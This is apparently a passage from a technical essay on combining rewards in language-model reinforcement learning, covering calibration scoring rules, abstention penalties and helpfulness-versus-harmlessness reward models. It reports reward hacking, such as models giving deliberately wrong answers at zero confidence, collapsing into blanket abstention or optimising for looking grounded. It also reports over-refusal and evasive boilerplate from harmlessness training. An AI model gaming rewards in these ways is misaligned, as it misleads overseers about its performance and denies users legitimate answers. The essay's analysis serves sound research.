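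Adaptive weights depend on a reward's statistics, not on whether the reward is worth optimizing. Before training in Li and colleagues' experiment, about 5 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct and 0.5 percent were negative numbers. The formulas above would initially give the reward for negative answers about three times the weight of the reward for correctness, because the reward for negative answers has a lower mean and varies more relative to that mean. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

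### An agent with a five-part reward

The same problem can arise when brevity means taking fewer actions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching for documents. Its reward combined five terms:

- **Correctness:** a score between 0 and 1 for word overlap with the reference answer, called F1.
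- **Grounding:** a bonus when the retrieved documents contained the words of the answer.
- **Cost:** a deduction for each search.
- **Redundancy:** a deduction for repeating similar searches.
- **Validity:** a deduction for malformed search commands.

The last four counted in full whether or not the answer was right. Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. About 88 percent of answers counted as grounded, and the agent made roughly one search per question. It had apparently learned to look economical and well supported, which was easier than finding the right answer.

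At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated responses. Verma doubled the maximum length in case truncation was the cause, and the collapse recurred at step 1,416. The next version changed the form of the reward:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − the three deductions),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The multiplier on the behavior terms is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Because it rises smoothly, a partly right answer still earns something for good grounding. The multiplier also cancels the deductions when F1 is 0, so a completely wrong answer costs the same after one search or ten. Verma warns that if F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate shuts out the behavior rewards altogether, and recommends first training on example solutions or easier questions.

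Later comparisons suggest that the gate mattered less than the first collapse implied. A run without it did not collapse but performed worse. A run with only the correctness reward collapsed and searched excessively, and Verma stopped it after about 600 steps. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, however, correctness alone had been the safest choice. Verma explains the difference by arguing that a single reward stops distinguishing between responses once they all score alike, whereas several rewards rarely level off at the same time. The agent's extra rewards seem to have helped it keep learning, even though their unrestricted sum had led it away from right answers.

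## Rewarding correct answers while penalising misplaced confidence

A length penalty can change a model's confidence as a side effect. A developer can also reward confidence directly by having the model state the probability that its answer is right. If a program can check the answer, it can also score the stated probability. The developer can then calculate how the two rewards will offset each other instead of estimating it from samples.

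Neither a correctness reward nor a calibration reward works alone. The first gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty, and the second gives a wrong answer the maximum score if the model reports zero confidence in it.

### What a calibration reward does on its own

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to answer 63 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. When they trained it further on a calibration reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect.

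The reward was based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If c is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

penalty = (c − outcome)².

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

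p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Reporting confidence honestly makes the first term zero. The second term does not depend on the report, and it is zero only if the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, because forecasts don't affect the weather, but a language model can make it zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer. At p = 0.63, an honest report loses 0.23 points on average, while a deliberate error honestly reported as wrong loses none.

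Damani and colleagues also prevented the collapse without a correctness reward by letting the calibration reward change only the part of the response after the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62 percent.

### Adding the two rewards together

Their main method adds one point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)².

They trained the original Qwen2.5-7B model on this reward, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

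| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model claimed near-certainty almost every time, so its calibration error of 0.37 equalled its share of wrong answers. The combined reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7 percent instead of 72.9. The error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21.

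Much of the gain is also possible without combining rewards. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, matched the combined-reward model's calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67). However, the classifier requires running a second large model, and it was less well calibrated on HotpotQA.

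### How much weight calibration can have

As p, the probability that the answer is correct, rises from zero, the calibration score at first falls by one point per unit of p, and the correctness reward rises at the same rate. The combined reward works because these changes cancel where the incentive to answer wrongly is strongest. If calibration had a heavier weight, the combined reward would at first fall as p rose.

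Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study a family of rewards called Brier-k, in which k is the weight on calibration:

right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −kc².

A model that gives its best answer and reports c = p earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, while one that deliberately answers incorrectly and reports c = 0 earns 0.

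| Chance of being right | Calibration only | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The expected reward for honest effort is p × [1 − k(1 − p)], so the joint loophole exists whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. Honest effort always earns more than a deliberate error when k = 1, but earns less when k = 2 and p is below 0.5.

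For k = 2, the reward for honest effort is lowest at p = 0.25 (in general, at p = (k − 1)/(2k)). Below that point, a small improvement in accuracy lowers the reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, small improvements raise it, but giving up still earns a higher reward. When the model states low confidence, a right answer can score lower than a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.1, for example, a right answer scores −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02.

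When k = 1, right and wrong answers given with zero confidence both earn 0, so a model that has learned to report zero confidence gains nothing from becoming more accurate unless its confidence also rises. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

The gate that protected correctness from a brevity reward would fail here. If calibration were scored only on correct answers, confident errors would go unpenalised, and the model would earn the most reward by always claiming certainty.

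### Why the penalty is squared

A developer might instead penalize the absolute gap between confidence and outcome. The expected penalty is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c.

The expected penalty is linear in the stated confidence c, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimises it. At p = 0.6, honestly reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while reporting 1 gives 0.40. At p = 0.4, reporting 0 gives the lowest expected penalty. The stated confidence would therefore show only whether p is above or below one half.

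Adding a correctness reward doesn't fix this. A right answer given with confidence c would earn c and a wrong one −c, so a model that is right with probability p would earn (2p − 1)c on average. When p is below 0.5, the model does best by reporting zero confidence. It then earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so the reward gives it no incentive to answer correctly. Comparing confidence with the success rate over many attempts, instead of with a single outcome, would weaken the pull towards the extremes.

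### Conditions for a safe scheme

Tan and colleagues describe a reward scheme as a pair of curves, one giving the reward for a right answer at each confidence level and the other the reward for a wrong answer. They call a scheme non-hackable if honest reporting is optimal and an honest model never loses by becoming more accurate. For smooth curves, they prove that this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

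- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
- At confidence c, the rise in one curve and the fall in the other are in the ratio 1 − c to c.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Under the second condition, a model scores best by stating its confidence honestly. At c = 0.8, a small increase in confidence that adds 1 point to a right answer must subtract 4 points from a wrong one, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Brier-k always meets the first two conditions but meets the third only when k is at most 1, because a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k.

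Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. No fixed bonus for correctness can make a right answer outscore a wrong one at every confidence level, because ln(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. With a bonus of one point, a deliberate error given with near-zero confidence scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. A developer can prevent this by reducing the weight on the score and forbidding extremely low confidence. Tan and colleagues saw no exploitation with a weight of 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5 percent.

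### Exploitation on real questions

To test whether models find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets. One was a version of HotpotQA that they made harder by removing two source paragraphs per question at random. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Log-1" is the logarithmic score plus one point for correctness, and the Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions.

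| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

On modified HotpotQA, the model exploited Brier-2 mainly on hard questions. Relative to training on correctness alone, accuracy fell by 54 percent on hard questions and by 16 percent on easy ones. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and calibration might see slightly lower accuracy and better calibration, without noticing that the model had stopped attempting hard questions.

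The formula predicts when giving up would earn a higher reward, but not whether training will lead the model to give up. Brier-2 did almost no damage on hard BigMath problems, although the model solved only a third of them. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to zero at every difficulty level, presumably even on questions that the model could have answered correctly more than half the time.

Damani and colleagues' results with the logarithmic score were similarly mixed. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. Training with the logarithmic score reduced accuracy to zero, while training with the Brier score gave 34 percent. On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward caused no collapse, and accuracy was 59.5 percent.

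Removing the incentive to fail does not guarantee good training. The hybrid scheme has no such incentive, yet it led to accuracy 20 points lower on easy DeepMath problems than rewarding correctness alone.

### Choosing which way to err

Safe schemes can differ in how they penalise honest mistakes about confidence. The table, calculated from Tan and colleagues' formulas, shows how much a model with p = 0.5 loses on average if it reports 0.7 or 0.3 instead.

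| Scheme | Loss from reporting 0.7 | Loss from reporting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

A model unsure of its own accuracy does better to overstate its confidence under Overconfidence-4 and to understate it under the last two schemes. The hybrid's asymmetry grows with p. At p = 0.7, reporting 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.130, compared with 0.047 for reporting 0.5.

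Across three small models and several datasets, the trained models' biases tended to follow this order, with the most overconfidence after training on correctness alone. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious by choosing a different scheme, without creating an incentive to answer wrongly.

### Letting the model decline to answer

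Another approach drops the number and lets the model say that it doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only when p exceeds 0.5. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) show that the threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ) if a wrong answer scores −λ instead of −1.

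Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from CRAG, along with retrieved documents. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the confidence threshold for answering to 0.25 and 0.75, respectively.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
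| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The neutral reward for abstaining halved the number of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with rewarding only right answers. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time.

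Telling a model about the penalty is much less effective than training on it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, although more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong.

The same researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, about 15 percent of its answers were wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought this below 2 percent, and the model abstained mostly on hard puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10 percent later. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle.

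### How abstention can take over

A threshold of 20/21, or 95 percent, is demanding, but a model that abstains on everything has stopped answering even the questions it could reliably get right. Che and colleagues explain how a penalty for errors can cause this.

Suppose half the training questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. The threshold for answering is 0.82, so the model should answer the first half and decline the second. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, or −1.475 overall. If the same parameters govern the tendency to answer on all questions, the large losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. Average reward still rises from −1.475 towards zero, so the training curve shows improvement even as the model declines more of the easy questions it should answer.

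Once the model rarely answers, it has trouble recovering. The reward's push on the tendency to answer is proportional to

P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.001 at P = 0.001. One might expect the KL penalty to pull the policy back to the reference policy, but Che and colleagues prove that its pull contains the same factor and fades at the same rate. Complete abstention isn't even far away in KL terms. If the reference policy answers every question with a probability of 88 percent, the distance is only 2.1 nats, which costs 0.02 points at β = 0.01.

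GRPO adds a further distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of 64 responses with 63 abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −7.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. When answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 0.5.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. It had not lost the knowledge, because it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three runs.

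A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The puzzle-solving model that temporarily stopped answering easy questions may have gone through a shorter version of the same process.

The fix is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to apply the threshold only afterwards. Che and colleagues used the Brier score plus a correctness reward weighted twice as heavily. In the smaller model, the share of questions on which confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The confidence came from a linear readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test confidence stated in words.

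The analysis is consistent with TruthRL's success. With a penalty of 1, GRPO's distortion has no effect. The untrained Llama model also gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents, so answering did not lose points on average.

### Confidence targets that the user sets

A fixed penalty trains a model for one confidence threshold, but a medical question may need more caution than a quiz question. He and colleagues wanted a single model that could take a target from the prompt, such as 0.9, and answer only when its chance of being right is at least that high. For a target t, the model loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

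Wu and colleagues had earlier trained a model that ignored the target, which He and colleagues attribute to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of a group's responses are wrong and half abstain, the advantages are −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions, whatever the target. Without the division, they are −0.5 and +0.5 at t = 0.5, and −4.5 and +4.5 at t = 0.9, so the model can learn to distinguish between targets.

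The high targets then dominate training, since the penalty at t = 0.99 is 99 points. He and colleagues multiply all the rewards for a target by (1 − t)^b, which shrinks the large penalties but does not change the threshold. They raise b gradually from 0 to 1, because large differences help the model learn early but make later training unstable.

Across eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19 percent of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49 percent at 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 percent, but did not always meet the target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model could answer about 5 percent, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

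He and colleagues also connect these targets to the Brier score. A model that answers whenever its confidence c is at least the target t would earn 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. Averaging this reward over all targets from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is Brier-1. Training on Brier-1 therefore prepares a model for all targets at once, although something else must compare its confidence with the user's target.

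In a direct comparison, that approach scored better overall at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but training on explicit targets scored better at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236).

### The need for a checkable answer

All of these schemes need a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right. Suppose a grader accepts one wrong answer in five. A model that is right half the time then gets credit 60 percent of the time, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating a confidence of 0.6. If the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepts, it earns the full reward by giving such answers with complete certainty. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could destabilize training.

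Most open-ended requests have no checker, so the closest substitute is a learned judge, which may itself reward a confident tone. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a judge that gives credit for hedged text makes the scoring rule less proper. A single confidence figure is also a poor fit for a long response, which may contain many claims of varying reliability. Tan and colleagues' proofs cover only single answers that are either completely right or completely wrong.

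## Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers usually learn helpfulness and harmlessness scores from human or AI judgments, because no program can check whether a reply helps its user or would help the user hurt someone. The helpfulness score tends to favor complying with requests, and the harmlessness score tends to favor refusing them. Researchers call training on several such scores multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and this pair is its main test case. A combined score that rated complying and refusing equally would be useless, because the model has to comply with some requests and refuse others.

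### Anthropic's assistants of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to train for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply.

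Reward models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other dataset, so the two scores conflicted. A single reward model trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models did so more easily. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

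They then trained policies on the mixed reward model. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that". This is much easier to learn than being helpful, so training favored the easier reward, as it did with brevity and correctness.

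The data made this worse. The crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the evasive answers to crowdworkers having rewarded them. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model, which compared replies using written principles. They trained one reward model on both these labels and human helpfulness labels. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness.

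Crowdworkers were also now instructed to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. With this instruction, the earlier kind of assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because the assistant was becoming more evasive. The same change might have counted as progress under the old instruction, which was only to choose the more harmless reply.

### Is the comforting phrase a joint loophole?

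Too much training with the new method made models overly harsh or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

These replies would be a joint loophole only if they had both a high combined reward and low true quality. Their combined reward was probably high, since the phrase is unlikely to have spread unless the mixed reward model favored it or something that came with it. But it is doubtful that their true quality was low, because the reply about race was a sound answer with a pointless addition, which is a milder fault than a confident wrong answer or a nine-token guess.

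It is also unclear whether both goals contributed to the phrase. It appeared in replies to provocative prompts, where the harmlessness labels matter most, and one of the principles behind those labels asked which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. A preference for friendliness in the harmlessness labels alone could explain the phrase. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers scored replies with three reward models, one trained on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on a mixture of the two. Using these models to score the same replies with and without the phrase would show whether the reward for it came from one goal or both.

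The phrase may be a case of bias substitution. The old labels rewarded evasion, and once the researchers removed that bias, the policy learned to give reassurance instead. But they also changed the source of the labels and the starting model, so the comparison is not controlled.

Several changes seemed to help, judging by samples of the models' replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 principles in labeling instead of one. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, its preferences were close to certain, and policies trained on them gave more extreme replies. Limiting the preferences to between 40 and 60 percent made the replies less extreme.

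### Three formulas for combining the scores

A mixed reward model learns a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness within a single network. With two separate models, the developer has to choose a formula for combining their scores. Suppose a user asks about something with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The table below lists helpfulness and safety scores for four possible replies, and the reward each earns under the formulas that follow.

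| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Switch, tagged prompt | Switch, untagged prompt | Penalty, λ = 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Instructions minus some details | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.57 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

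*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a switch:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Meta then rescaled the result to balance it against the KL penalty. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so the bare refusal scores highest. On an untagged prompt, the reward for any reply above the threshold depends only on helpfulness, so the instructions with some details removed score highest. In Meta's tests, 89 percent of replies below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of unsafe replies fell below it.

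Meta's two reward models opposed each other less than Anthropic's single-purpose models did, because each was trained partly on the other's kind of data. On Meta's safety comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the human choice 62.8 percent of the time, nearly as often as the safety model (64.5 percent).

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treat safety as a limit to respect. A cost model gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Training then maximizes average helpfulness subject to

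average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d sets the safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty:

reward = helpfulness − λ × cost.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

new ln λ = old ln λ + step size × λ × (average cost + d).

The penalty therefore grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while it is below the limit. In the table, cost is 1 − 2 × safety. The safe overview scores highest at λ = 2, but the instructions with some details removed would score highest at λ = 0.2, and the bare refusal would at λ = 10.

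Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with new attacks on the model from the second round onward. The share of harmful replies fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators rated the final model higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. With very high or very low values, the model did well on one goal but poorly on the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the model trained with the adaptive penalty.

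In theory, adapting λ should not change the final policy. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum under the limit is also the optimum for a fixed λ equal to the final adaptive value. The advantage of adapting λ must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from a good fixed value that the seven trials did not include. A similar constraint failed to prevent guessing in the mathematics experiments on brevity, so the advantage is not universal.

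Limiting only the average cost lets a policy offset a seriously harmful reply with excessive caution elsewhere. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every reply but switched to the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

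### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used the third formula to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. They wanted to replace training that taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, trained that way, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material in response to a neutral question. It refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

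The product is zero for a severe violation, however helpful, and close to zero for a bare refusal. A refusal that includes an explanation and useful alternatives scores higher, because helpfulness can be indirect. But a less safe reply can still score higher than a safer one if its gain in helpfulness is proportionally larger than its loss in safety. In the table, the instructions with some details removed score 0.63, while the safe overview scores 0.57. The formula therefore needs a safety score that falls steeply as replies become dangerous.

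The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. According to an automatic grader, the safe-completion model's replies were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe replies, its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones.

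Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, two models that differ in much more than safety training.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained for safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. On prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

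These results support the whole training method more than the formula itself. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, and the researchers did not compare the product with a sum or a constraint while keeping everything else the same.

### How correlated rewards move the point of harm

None of the three formulas specifies how far to optimize. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the "proxy point", the value beyond which raising a proxy reward lowers true quality. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text metrics stood in for true quality.

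When training used either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards did not peak at the two proxy points found separately.

A small calculation shows why correlation would cause this. Let x and y be the two rewards, and let true quality be x + y − (x² + y²)/2, which peaks when both are 1. If training on x alone also changes y by ρ times as much, quality peaks at

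x = (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, the peak is at 1.2, so the separate proxy point is too high a target for joint training. With ρ = −0.5, as with opposing rewards, the peak is at 0.4, because every gain in x lowers y. In that case, a developer who tested each reward separately would stop both too early.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint proxy points as targets. Their best method kept the policy close to its starting point while multipliers held each reward at its target. The multipliers could become negative, which pushed down a reward that had risen too far. This method beat training with fixed weights and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the separately measured proxy points.

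The study shows that joint and separate proxy points can differ, but it tested only one pair of rewards, so it does not measure how the gap depends on the correlation between rewards. The method also needs some access to the true reward, which is hard to obtain for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why the best trade-off between two proxies can be a bad one

Developers often compare policies by plotting their helpfulness scores against their harmlessness scores. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one score without doing worse on the other. But if the scores are proxies, being on the front is only weak evidence of true quality.

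Suppose both reward models also favor a warm tone:

helpfulness proxy = helpfulness + 0.5 × warmth

safety proxy = safety + 0.5 × warmth.

As in the worked example with graders A and B, let the three features be independent and normally distributed, and fix the KL divergence at 2 nats. Each weighting of the proxies then gives one policy on the front.

| Weight on helpfulness proxy | Shift in helpfulness | Shift in safety | Shift in warmth |
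|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5, without the warmth bias | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

No weighting of the two reward models removes the extra warmth, just as no weighting removes the graders' shared preference for confidence. Equal weights produce the most warmth, because they halve the weight on each real goal while the combined reward still rises just as steeply with warmth. The equally weighted policy is a perfect compromise as measured by the proxy rewards, but it gives up almost a fifth of the possible gain in both helpfulness and safety. A policy that refuses everything can also be on the Pareto front, if no other policy is as safe.

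### Over-refusal and empty answers

Meta varied the amount of safety data in Llama 2's training and found that adding more made replies to risky prompts safer without lowering the average helpfulness score. It also increased over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Over-refusal remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent, but was much more common on prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

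The problem persists in some newer models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent. These rates barely correlated with how often the models complied with harmful requests (−0.03), so a model that over-refuses more is not reliably safer. There could still be a trade-off within a single model, because the 21 models also differ in ability and training.

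*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found a trade-off when it compared two existing safety methods on the same models. SafeChain reduced refusals of benign requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while R2D blocked harmful requests but often refused many more benign ones. The paper's own method balanced the two goals better, though it still refused some benign requests.

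Part of the conflict comes from errors in training rather than from the goals themselves. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate harmless wording in the safety data with refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in such data into a stock refusal statement and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. A model that mistakes "Where can I shoot a good photo?" for a threat can become more helpful without becoming less safe.

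Refusal rates miss replies that are safe but empty. In Meta's 2023 tests, the Falcon model produced few violations on single questions, largely because its answers were a sentence or two long, and raters often marked them as safe but unhelpful. OpenAI's four-point helpfulness scale measures this more directly. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, concrete alternatives score 3 and a full answer scores 4. The gain from safe-completion training on malicious requests is therefore a real improvement over bare refusals, but a model that attached the same paragraph of safety advice to every refusal would still score 2.

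## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

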